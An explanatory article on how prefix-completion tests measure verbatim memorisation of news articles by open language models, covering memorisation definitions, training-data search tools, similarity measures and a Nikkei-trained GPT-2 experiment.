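# Verbatim memorisation of news articles by open large language models, and how prefix-completion tests measure it

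## How a prefix-completion test works

A large language model writes by predicting what text comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web, that includes news articles. A trained model can sometimes reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, an ability researchers call verbatim memorisation. The usual way to look for it is a prefix-completion test, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a published article, the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with the article's own words. The method is several years old, but *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still describes it as the common measure. The New York Times attached a 127-page exhibit of such completions to its 2023 suit against OpenAI, as Stanford AI Lab notes in an article on the method.

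### Prediction and storage

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "The dog barked at the", "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). One token is then added to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

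A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, although differences in hardware or numerical precision can occasionally change it. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different continuations on different runs. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens.

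Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises

−log ∏ f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where f is the probability the model gives a token after all the tokens before it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the ideal solution to this problem is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models come nowhere near that. The early OpenAI model GPT-2 predicted its training text only about 10% better, by this measure, than text it had never met, and figures of this kind had encouraged the belief that such models copy next to nothing. But the average concealed individual passages that GPT-2 could recite.

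Lemley and Cooper consider a passage memorised when the model's probabilities are so sharply peaked that a single continuation dominates. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will reproduce a 50-token continuation in about one of every 200 runs. To reproduce it in half of all runs, the model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99%.

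Few texts reach that level, and it is hard to guess which ones will. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. When they used the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model produced plausible but invented text.

### One test, step by step

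To test whether a model has memorised a news article, a tester takes the article's text, without captions and menus, and splits it into tokens with the model's own tokeniser. Tokens 1 to 50 might serve as the prefix, with tokens 51 to 100 held back as the reference. The model receives only the prefix and generates fifty tokens by greedy decoding, which the tester compares with the reference. Under the strictest rule, all fifty tokens must match; looser rules give credit for partial similarity.

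The procedure suits base models, which are trained only to continue text. A model trained further as a chat assistant may comment on the passage instead of continuing it.

The 50-token length is a convention. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) required an exact match on the next 50 tokens, after prefixes that ranged from 50 tokens to several hundred. In its data, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters or 25 words. Other researchers have used 32 tokens each for the prefix and the continuation.

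Testing one article gives only a yes or no result, so testers need many articles to estimate a rate. Carlini, Lee and colleagues drew about 50,000 sequences at a time, because running the whole 800GB training set through their largest model would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor. What the rate means depends heavily on how the tester draws the sample. One of their samples was uniformly random, so it can be used to estimate how much of the training set a model has memorised. Another deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times in the data, so its percentages are useful for comparing models but are of little use for estimating memorisation across the whole training set.

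The yes-or-no result can also depend on a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one 50-token reference on Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding gets the first 36 tokens right but misses the next, because the correct token ranks second in probability, and the continuation then diverges from the reference. If it had chosen the correct token there, every remaining token would also have been right. With top-k sampling (k = 40), the full reference appears in 16.2% of runs. If a single run succeeds with probability p, then n runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here, the first success takes about six runs on average, and fourteen runs give a better than 90% chance of at least one.

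A failed greedy test is weak evidence that a model has not memorised the article. There is less reason to worry that a tester can extract any text from a model by supplying enough of it first. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that longer prefixes extract more text only where the model has memorised more.

### Discoverable, extractable and k-eidetic memorisation

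In the test just described, the tester already has the article. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call the memorisation it finds discoverable. If a training text consists of a prefix p followed by a passage x, the model has discoverably memorised x if it produces x when given p. They use the term extractable memorisation for the harder case, in which someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce x.

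They treat the discoverable figure as an upper bound on what a model has memorised, though the Pythia example suggests that a single greedy run can underestimate the amount memorised. The two cases are also somewhat harder to separate for news, because the opening of an article is often free to read, and someone who has never seen the rest can still prompt the model with the true prefix.

A third definition, from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, accounts for how common the passage is. A string is k-eidetic memorised if some prefix makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. Repeats within a document are not counted, so a sentence that occurs ten times on one page still has k = 1. A smaller k makes the recall more striking: reciting a paragraph from one web page is more notable than spelling a common word that appears in countless documents. The definition allows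 only short prefixes, because otherwise a prompt such as "Repeat the following sentence" would make every string count as memorised.

Terminology varies between papers. The 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues uses "extractable with k tokens of context" for what later papers call "discoverable", and its k is the length of the prefix.

None of these definitions fully excludes text that a model can complete without having memorised it. Stanford AI Lab describes a passage of medical abbreviations that occurs once in the training data of Pythia 6.9B and that the model completes word for word. The usual rule would count this as memorisation from a single exposure. But a version of the model saved before training reached the passage completes it just as well, because anyone who knows the abbreviations can fill in the expansions. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg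 and colleagues, 2026) argues that reproducing a training text is evidence of memorisation only when the model gives that text a higher probability than it gives comparable text it cannot have been trained on, called the control text.

### The models, and whether anyone can search their training text

A tester needs to know what text the model was trained on. Most models in this field are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. An open-data model also comes with its training text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) warns that open weights do not mean open data, and the difference determines which tests are possible.

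GPT-2, the oldest of the models here, is open-weight only, because OpenAI never released its training set. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI built the training set by collecting pages linked on Reddit, and had 40GB of text after removing duplicates. A tester can repeat the collection method, or look for a passage on the web and assume that the training set included it, but cannot check whether it did.

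Meta's LLaMA 7B, from 2023, is in much the same position. *LLaMA* (2023) lists the training sources, all publicly available, and reports that training used most tokens only once, but Meta did not publish the assembled text. One source, a cleaned web collection called C4, is public and made up 15% of the mixture, so a tester who finds an article in C4 has good reason to think LLaMA was trained on it. An article missing from C4 could still have been in another training source.

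Two groups tried to reproduce LLaMA openly. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, recreated the training set from Meta's description, producing about 1.2 trillion tokens, and trained RedPajama-INCITE 7B on 1.001 trillion of them. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* models follow LLaMA's training recipe over 1 trillion tokens. The first version, which includes a 7B model, used RedPajama, and the second used a different mixture of open data.

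These models are only rough substitutes for LLaMA, and the difference is clear for news. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated snapshots. Weber and colleagues place LLaMA's snapshots between 2017 and 2020. Meta had not specified which ones it used, and Weber and colleagues chose five from 2019 to early 2023. A news report from 2022 could therefore be in RedPajama but not in LLaMA's crawl data. Even an article in RedPajama may not have been used to train RedPajama-INCITE 7B, because the training run covered fewer tokens than the corpus holds.

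Researchers built the remaining two families for study. Pythia is a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text (*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, 2024). Every size was trained on the data in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023). The developers also released versions saved during training, which let Stanford AI Lab go back to a point in training before the medical passage appeared.

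OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its first training corpus, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released the corpus with the paper *Dolma* because even open models often come without their training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, also released with their full training text. The newer models in *Olmo 3* (2025) were trained on a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens.

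*Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by a developer of the search tool infini-gram, observes that a dataset of a dozen terabytes can sit on a public site while nobody can tell what is in it. Infini-gram makes a corpus searchable by building an index that finds exact strings. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, a search for "University of Washington" in RedPajama takes under a second and returns 2,349,754 occurrences. Indexes are available for RedPajama, the Pile, C4, Dolma and the OLMo 2 data, which cover the training data of Pythia, OLMo 2, RedPajama-INCITE and the first OpenLLaMA. There is no index for the second OpenLLaMA's main web ingredient, where its news would mostly be. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, offered by the Allen Institute, that traces a passage of OLMo's output back to matching training text.

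### Why news suits the test, and where it causes trouble

Because news articles are dated, a tester can use a model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, to separate articles that may be in that data from articles that cannot be. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) did this with the New York Times, comparing 100 articles from no later than December 27, 2022 with 90 from July 5, 2024 onwards, after the last of the tested models had finished training. The later articles cannot be in the training data, though they may repeat older wording that is. The earlier articles are likely but not certain to be in it, because the crawl may have missed some.

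A newspaper's paywall can determine where a test splits an article into prefix and reference. Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, object that splitting a text after a fixed number of tokens ignores whether the reference is worth protecting. Many newspapers already split their articles in a way that takes this into account, with a free opening followed by a part for subscribers. In the paper's corpus of articles from the Japanese business publisher Nikkei, the free part is the first 200 words or half the article, whichever is shorter. The test uses the free part as the prefix and the first sentence behind the paywall as the reference.

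Ishihara and Takahashi could do so safely because they trained their own models on the full text. If a model was trained on a web crawl, the paywall may have blocked the crawler too, in which case the reference text was not in the training data and the model could not have memorised it.

Republication is the larger complication. Newspapers buy reports from agencies, so the same report appears on many sites. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) examined RealNews, a collection of 31 million web news articles whose makers had already removed obvious duplicates. It still found that 13.63% of the articles were near-duplicates of others, and that 19.4% of the tokens lay in 50-token strings that occurred more than once. Many of the near-duplicates were the same article on several news sites. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so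 a test on agency reports is more likely to find it, but the result is a poor guide to how a model treats a newspaper's own reporting. If 300 sites carried a report, k is 300 for its text, and a match does not show which site the model learned it from.

The copies are not always identical either, because editors shorten and rewrite them. In a collection of historical American newspaper articles, *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) found that two printings of the same story shared on average only about 30% of their three-word sequences. Web reprints may well stay closer to the original than those printings did, but a tester who takes the reference text from one paper's website could still mark a model wrong for reciting another paper's version perfectly.

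A model can match an article's wording without having memorised that article, because quotations and stock phrases appear in many places. Nasr and colleagues measured how much wording news articles share, using articles published after the largest public training sets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to set 50 tokens as the threshold for copying. The exception for quotations matters more for journalism than for most kinds of writing. A minister's statement can easily exceed 50 tokens, and a model that learned it from one report can complete it in another, even one published after the model's training ended.

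## Scoring and highlighting the matching text

After the model has written its continuation, the tester has to decide how closely it resembles the reference. Researchers use at least seven measures for this, some of them borrowed from other work such as grading machine translation, and the measures disagree about which departures from the original matter. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the reference reads

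*The council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the old bridge*

and the model writes

*The council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close the old bridge*

Each sentence has 13 words, and they differ in two.

### Measures that need an unbroken match

Exact match over a fixed length is the strict rule from the previous section. It gives the bridge sentence a score of 0, the same as a continuation about a different town. But computers can find exact strings in enormous texts very quickly. Nasr and colleagues kept to exact matches for this speed, since they had to check billions of tokens of model output against training sets of up to trillions of tokens. They searched with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text.

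Forward match counts identical text from the start of the continuation to the first difference. Here it is 3 words, "The council voted". The Pythia 12B passage described earlier, in which greedy decoding first differed from the article at the 37th token, has a forward match of 36 tokens. The measure counts the correct start of a recitation that later breaks off, but it misses any matching text after the first error, such as the seven words in the bridge sentence where the model returns to the article's wording.

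Those seven words, "on Tuesday to close the old bridge", are the longest common substring, meaning the longest unbroken stretch that occurs in both texts, wherever it begins. This measure can find a match even when the model's output starts differently from the article. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* adds that it tolerates small differences between the tester's copy of an article and the copy in the training data, such as a stray caption. Longer texts offer more chances for a long accidental match, but the effect was mostly weak in that paper's tests on four large models, where the correlation between the length of the expected text and the longest stretch ranged from −0.12 to 0.29. Some papers call this measure the longest contiguous subsequence, which is easily confused with the longest common subsequence, a different measure.

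### Measures that allow gaps

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. The bridge sentence scores 11 because every word except the two figures matches. The measure still counts words that follow the article's order after an interruption, so it works well on long recitations with occasional slips.

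The longest common subsequence can also include coincidental matches, especially when the tester counts characters. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "a crown on a dog". They share the meaningless subsequence "crown o a dog", but their longest common substring, the longest unbroken stretch they share, is only "rown" and a space. The effect grows with the length of the texts. When the same researchers asked GPT-4 for articles published after its training had ended, the longest common subsequence with the real text averaged 1,286 characters, while the longest common substring averaged 29.

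ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures designed to grade automatic summaries, turns the longest common subsequence into a proportion. The tester divides the subsequence's length by the length of the reference to get the share of the reference that the model reproduced, and separately by the length of the continuation to get the share of the model's text that matches the reference. ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of these two shares. In the example both are 11/13, so the score is 0.85. ROUGE-L counts matching words that appear in the same order, even if they are not adjacent.

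Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The bridge sentence needs two substitutions, so its distance is 2. Long texts need more edits than short ones, so testers normalise the distance by dividing it by a length, which here gives 2/13, or 0.15. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* divides by the length of the expected text, while Ishihara and Takahashi divide by the longer of the two and report the result as a similarity, so higher numbers mean closer copies. On their scale the bridge sentence would score 0.85.

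Hamming distance is a simpler measure that compares the texts position by position, and it also gives 2 here. But if the model inserted one extra word at the start of a fifty-word passage, every later word would shift one place and almost every position would count as a mismatch. Edit distance would count only two edits, one for the extra word and one for the word pushed off the end. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses edit distance and accepts a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the reference.

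BLEU, originally a measure for machine translation, works with short word sequences. The tester lists every single word, pair, triple and run of four in the continuation, and finds what share of each also occurs in the reference. If those four shares are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalises continuations shorter than the reference and equals 1 when the two lengths are the same. A sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so a model cannot raise its score by repeating itself. In the example, 11 of 13 words match, as do 8 of 12 pairs, 6 of 11 triples and 4 of 10 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.59. Runs of four have the lowest match rate because a single wrong word can break up to four of them.

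The usual cut-off comes from *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which counts a 50-token continuation as a near-verbatim copy if its BLEU score exceeds 0.75. Ippolito and colleagues chose this figure by reading examples. The three borderline cases they print, which score between 0.76 and 0.79, are a monologue about nostalgia, the lyrics of a pop song and a copyright licence. All are easy to recognise despite dropped words and altered punctuation. Every example they read above the cut-off was plainly memorised, and so were some below it. They warn that the cut-off may still include some text wrongly and miss some copies, and that a human judge might not accept every case.

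BLEU penalises scattered word changes more than a single rewritten clause, whereas edit distance counts every changed word equally. In a 50-word passage without repeated phrases, a model can change four evenly spaced words and still meet the BLEU cut-off with a score of 0.79, but changing a fifth lowers the score to 0.73, which falls short. If the changed words are next to each other, the model can change ten and still meet the cut-off.

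### Which measures would call the example memorised

The table compares the scores for the bridge sentence and a second invented continuation, "On Tuesday the council voted 7 to 2 to close the old bridge", which keeps the right figures and moves the date. Both columns count in words and ignore capitalisation.

| Measure | Figures changed | Date moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Forward match | 3 words | 0 words |
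| Longest common substring | 7 words | 6 words |
| Longest common subsequence | 11 words | 11 words |
| Edit distance (normalised) | 2 (0.15) | 4 (0.31) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Neither continuation counts as memorised under exact match or the 0.75 rule for BLEU. Both are within five edits of the reference, but that limit is for 50 tokens, and a proportional limit for a sentence of this length would be one edit. The remaining measures have no generally accepted cut-off. Both sentences would count as memorised with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.8, but neither would with a cut-off of 0.9.

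Whether a passage counts as memorised also depends on how much matching text surrounds the changes. If the same two wrong figures appear in a 50-word passage that otherwise matches the article, BLEU rises to 0.91. That passage would count as memorised under both BLEU and the five-edit rule, but would still fail exact match.

The measures also rank the two sentences differently. Forward match and edit distance favour the one with the wrong vote, BLEU favours the one with the right vote, and ROUGE-L scores them equally. None of the measures checks whether the facts are correct, though the figures would matter most to most readers of news. The measures disagree on real articles as well as invented sentences. In one test in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, the same group of newspaper articles came first by longest common substring and last by longest common subsequence.

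### Coloured examples and how they mislead

Papers and court filings often print a continuation with the matching text in colour. A program aligns the continuation with the reference and colours whatever a chosen measure counts as a match, so the highlighting depends on the measure. Colouring only the forward match marks 3 of the 13 words in the first bridge sentence. Colouring every shared stretch of at least four words marks the last 7, and colouring the longest common subsequence marks 11, all but the two numbers. A reader would probably conclude from the first version that the model had failed to reproduce the sentence, and from the last that it had copied it.

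Cooper and colleagues instead colour the differences, with additions in blue and deletions in red, so a nearly perfect copy is almost entirely black. This makes the model's errors easy to see, though a reader used to seeing matches highlighted may misread it at first. The colouring is based on characters, but the distance printed beside it counts tokens, so the amount of colour does not correspond exactly to the number.

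The matching passages printed in papers are rarely typical. Ishihara and Takahashi print the longest forward match from a test on 1,000 articles, which runs for 48 Japanese characters and ends at a wrong yen figure. The average over all the articles was under one character. They report the average too, so readers of the whole paper need not be misled, but others can easily reproduce the highlighted passage without the table. To judge an example, readers need to know how many articles were tested and how the example was chosen, and ideally they should also see a few examples drawn at random.

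Forward match can understate copying when a figure changes. News is full of numbers, and a model that has learned the wording of a daily market report may well fill in another day's figure. The colouring stops there, even if the rest of the paragraph is word for word the same. Colouring every shared word, however short the match, can overstate copying. "The", "to", "said" and "on Tuesday" occur in nearly any two news reports, so unrelated text can look like a lightly edited copy. A minimum length for coloured stretches removes most of these matches. Another safeguard is to run the same program on a continuation of an article that the model cannot have seen, and to print the result next to the first. The matches in that continuation show the background level.

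Names, quotations and stock phrases are harder to deal with because they form long stretches of matching text. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stops a model from completing any ten-token string found ten or more times in the Pile, Pythia's training set. The strings it blocked included the full name of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum and the title of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. A model that writes out such a name must have learned it, but not necessarily from the article being tested.

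Sometimes the model has only copied a matching name from the prefix. The extreme case is the prompt mentioned earlier that tells the model to repeat a passage. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B such prompts for 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model reproduced both groups equally often. A prefix-completion test is much less extreme, but an article's opening usually introduces people and organisations that the next paragraph mentions again. Fair highlighting would leave words already in the prefix uncoloured and give quoted speech its own colour.

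### How long a match must be

Short matches happen by chance, so testers need a minimum length, usually 50 tokens. That threshold was already a convention when Nasr and colleagues supplied evidence for it with the check described earlier, on news articles written after the RedPajama dataset was compiled. They set 25 tokens as the upper limit for accidental overlap, then doubled it to be "extremely conservative".

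The doubling is a safety margin. A match of 35 tokens is longer than any coincidence they found and may well be evidence of memorisation, but the rule does not count it. The check also measured only how much wording articles share by accident, whereas a prefix-completion test gives the model the start of a text and has it predict what follows. Very regular text, such as the medical abbreviations in the previous section, can therefore meet the threshold without having been memorised. Nasr and colleagues excluded the crudest cases, such as runs of blank space and lists of numbers, by also requiring that a matching string have high entropy, meaning that it is varied enough not to be repetitive. This would not exclude a legal disclaimer or the standard paragraph about a company that a news agency puts at the end of its reports.

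Evidence of memorisation weakens quickly as matches get shorter than 50 tokens. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* found that OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token passages it had never seen about a quarter as often as passages from its training data, while at 50 tokens such false matches almost disappeared. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens for their filter to catch as much copying as possible, accepting that it would also block common expressions. That is reasonable for a filter, where a false match only leads to a slightly different word, but in a test of whether a model memorised a particular article, a false match would wrongly indicate that it had.

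The bridge sentence is far too short to count by this standard. Even if the model had reproduced all 13 words perfectly, the match would probably have been under 25 tokens, a length that articles can share by chance. A two-sentence news brief can be shorter than 50 tokens, so the rule can't identify it as memorised even if the model recites all of it.

### Characters, words and tokens

All of the measures except BLEU, which people normally compute on words, work equally well on characters, words or tokens, but scores in different units are not comparable. The normalised edit distance of the bridge sentence is 0.15 in words (85% right) but 2/59, or 0.03, in characters (97% right), because each wrong figure is a single character.

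Tokens are the natural unit for testing one model, since the model reads and writes them, but they are awkward for comparing models because each family's tokeniser splits the same sentence differently. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* computed BLEU on words for this reason. Capitalisation also changes token counts. Ippolito and colleagues prompted models with famous speeches and song lyrics, both in their normal form and in capitals, and measured prompts and continuations in words because the same passage takes many more tokens in capitals.

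Some tokenisers split numbers into single digits, including the one described in *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-weight model for 34 European languages. With such a tokeniser, one wrong six-digit number can count as six edits, enough to exceed the five-edit allowance, but it would count as only one if edits were measured in words.

The difference between languages is larger still. Bergmanis and colleagues point out that a multilingual tokeniser may need several times as many tokens for a sentence in a language with little training data as for the same sentence in a well-represented language. Fifty tokens of Latvian may therefore hold far less text than fifty tokens of English, which makes an accidental match more likely. The filter that Ippolito and colleagues built used the tokeniser of GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose vocabulary comes from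 English text. It contained 4.7% of all ten-token strings in the English version of one collection of test sentences and 42.9% in the Russian version, since ten tokens of Russian might amount to only a common word or two. The check behind the 50-token rule was reported without separate results for each language, so a tester working on Lithuanian newspapers, for example, would have to repeat it.

Japanese and Chinese are written without spaces between words, so a word count depends on the program that divides the text and the dictionary it uses. Ishihara and Takahashi avoided this problem by measuring forward matches and edit distances in characters. However, character counts are not comparable across scripts, because 48 characters is about eight words in English but can be most of a long sentence in Japanese.

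### Exact or near-verbatim scoring

Exact match can miss obvious copies, which is the argument for looser scoring. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby* and found a passage that differed from the book only by a space beside a dash. The model had about a 78% chance of producing a near-verbatim version and less than one chance in a thousand of producing the exact text. On 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the references exactly and 1.62% within five edits. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages with the BLEU rule as with exact match.

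Exact match is also easy to evade. With the ten-token filter on, the 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo reproduced only 4 test passages exactly, down from more than 12,000. Some of the output was still unmistakably copied, because the filter blocked only certain strings, and a misspelling, a changed space or "&" in place of "and" was enough to get past it. Several companies now filter their chat models' output for copied text, so exact-match scores for those models may reflect the filter rather than how much the models have memorised.

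Cooper and colleagues tested how much the choice of looser measure matters by scoring the same Llama 2 70B output on *Winnie-the-Pooh* with both the five-edit rule and BLEU at 0.75 or above. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least one chance in a thousand of writing an acceptable version. Exact match found 624 such passages, the five-edit rule 895 and BLEU 1,012. The two looser rules agreed on 889. BLEU alone found 123 more, mostly passages in which changed line breaks or punctuation added up to more than five token edits. The five-edit rule alone found 6, several with invented words whose changed capitals broke up the runs of four that BLEU compares. The researchers read the passages on which the two rules disagreed and found that all were close copies. Neither rule found any matches for a more recent book that the model had not seen.

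There is good evidence that the two common cut-offs are strict enough for children's fiction, which has distinctive wording. News is harder to judge, because reports of a central bank's decision or a company's quarterly results follow set forms, and two reporters at the same press conference will write sentences that overlap heavily. Looser measures count more of this overlap as a match, and measures of similar meaning are the loosest. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* compared texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar content close together. By that measure, GPT-4's output was as close to articles it had never seen (0.65) as to older articles that were probably in its training data (0.63). Such scores reflect the topic, which the tester had supplied in the prompt.

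Exact match requires no judgement about where similarity becomes copying. Its errors are also easier to accept, because it misses copies and so gives a figure that the true amount is likely to exceed. Ippolito and colleagues argue at length that exact match is too narrow, but still regard it as an efficient test for undeniable memorisation. It is also the only kind of matching that takes little enough computation to run against a whole training set. This helps with news, because a continuation sometimes recites a text other than its reference. Cooper and colleagues saw a few cases in which a model went on with a passage from elsewhere in the same book. A comparison with the one true reference scores such a continuation as a failure, however loose the measure.

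A tester can check whether a looser rule accepts too many matches by applying it to control text. Cooper and colleagues did this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after OLMo 2 was trained. The match rate stayed close to zero even with five edits allowed, so the extra matches on the training passages were very probably recall. This result may not hold for news, however, because five edits are enough to replace every figure in a short market report. A model that had learned only the template of such a report would pass the test without having memorised the article.

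## Tests on models trained on known news articles

Researchers who train a model themselves know which articles it was trained on. Ishihara and Takahashi did this with the Nikkei corpus introduced earlier. Later experiments also controlled how many times each passage appeared in training, but used encyclopedia and book text instead of news.

### The Nikkei experiment

Ishihara and Takahashi trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on the full text of articles from Nikkei's online edition, published from its launch in March 2010 to the end of 2021. The corpus contained between one and two billion tokens. They saved the model after 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 epochs (passes through the corpus), so the five versions differ only in how many times the model had gone through the same articles.

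The test used 1,000 randomly chosen 2021 articles from the training data, each split at the paywall. The free opening was the prefix, and was usually about 200 characters long. (The paper also gives the unit as words, but its charts and the follow-up study use characters.) The model produced one continuation by greedy decoding, for comparison with the first paywalled sentence. Only 25 of the openings ended at a punctuation mark, so the model usually had to begin by finishing a phrase.

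Some continuations match by chance, so Ishihara and Takahashi also ran the test on four general Japanese models of 0.1 to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia and web text. Forward match is measured in characters, and similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Longest forward match | Average forward match | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
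| Nikkei, 1 epoch | 0.1 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Nikkei, 5 epochs | 0.1 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Nikkei, 15 epochs | 0.1 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Nikkei, 30 epochs | 0.1 | 48 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Nikkei, 60 epochs | 0.1 | 48 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.1 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| General | 0.3 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| General | 0.7 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| General | 1.3 | 18 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Between 5 and 15 epochs, the longest match almost doubled to 48 characters, while the average fell slightly. The 48-character match came from an article that had scored 0 at 5 epochs. The average still fell because the scores of the other 999 articles dropped by about 100 characters in total. It stayed under one character because most articles scored zero in every version of the model.

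Ishihara and Takahashi argue for focusing on the articles with long matches, because even a few can be a problem for copyright or security. That is a good reason to report the maximum, but the maximum doesn't show how common long matches are. It also tends to grow with the number of articles tested, so a test on 10,000 articles might well have found a match longer than 48 characters.

The average is weak evidence of memorisation, because any competent model will often get the next character right when a prefix stops in the middle of a phrase. The largest general model, which was not trained on the Nikkei corpus, averaged 0.88 characters, about the same as the Nikkei model after 60 epochs. The general model of the same size, a fairer comparison, averaged 0.58, and the Nikkei model scored higher than that from 5 epochs on. Some of that lead could come from learning Nikkei's general writing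 style. Separating style from memorisation would have required running the same completion test on Nikkei articles outside the training data. The researchers collected 1,000 such articles, from January 2023, but used them only for a separate experiment on detecting training data.

### The basket-trading sentence

The 48-character match comes from a stock-market report. Its free opening ends with a remark that investors were worried about a rise in Covid-19 cases after the new year. The paywalled text begins with the news that about 6.5 billion yen of "basket trades" took place outside the Tokyo exchange's regular auction after the morning close. In these trades, large investors from Japan and abroad buy and sell many shares at once.

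After one epoch, the model continued with a plausible remark about two share indexes also falling. After five, it produced a quotation from an unnamed strategist who expected the market to trade in a range from 29,000 yen to 29,000 yen. From 15 epochs on, it wrote the basket-trading sentence, including the explanation of the term, and matched the article for 48 characters, up to the sum of money. It gave that sum incorrectly as 39.6 billion yen after 15 epochs, 41.2 billion after 30 and 34.4 billion after 60. Only the digits were wrong, so 55 of the sentence's 58 characters agreed with the article.

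Ishihara and Takahashi report that the memorised pattern occurs only once in the training set, but it is not clear whether "pattern" means the whole sentence, including the sum, or the 48 characters before it. The sentence reads like a standard line from a daily market report, in which only the figure changes. If the model had learned the sentence from this one article, the only figure it could have learned with it was 6.5 billion. Instead it gave three wrong figures between 34 and 42 billion, which look like the sums of ordinary trading days. The model had probably stored a template and filled the gap with a typical number.

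The second-longest match is also weaker evidence of memorisation than its length suggests, because most of it is the name of a conference. The free opening of an article on climate policy breaks off at "the 26th", and the paywalled text continues with the full official name of the United Nations climate conference, followed by "(COP26)". After one epoch, the Nikkei model completed the name, giving a forward match of 25 characters, and later versions matched two more characters of grammar. The article then reports that the countries resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, while the 60-epoch model's text says they drew up action plans for cutting carbon.

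Three of the four general models also named a climate conference, but they left out "United Nations" and so scored a forward match of one character. Two of them called it COP24. Ishihara and Takahashi conclude that the Nikkei model had learned how the newspaper writes the name. The edit-distance score hardly reflects this difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter general model has a forward match of 1 and the one-epoch Nikkei model has 25, but both have a similarity of 0.41.

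The longest match rose from 25 to 48 characters, but the shorter match is the name of a conference and the longer one is a stock phrase from market reporting. Neither is a reporter's own prose. The study gives good evidence that even a small model stores a newspaper's recurring wording, but much weaker evidence that the model stored particular articles. In the best example, the model got the sum wrong, and the sum is the one fact that distinguishes that day's report from the others. A reader would still have good reason to believe the sum, because the sentence around it is authentic Nikkei text.

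### Prefix length and detection

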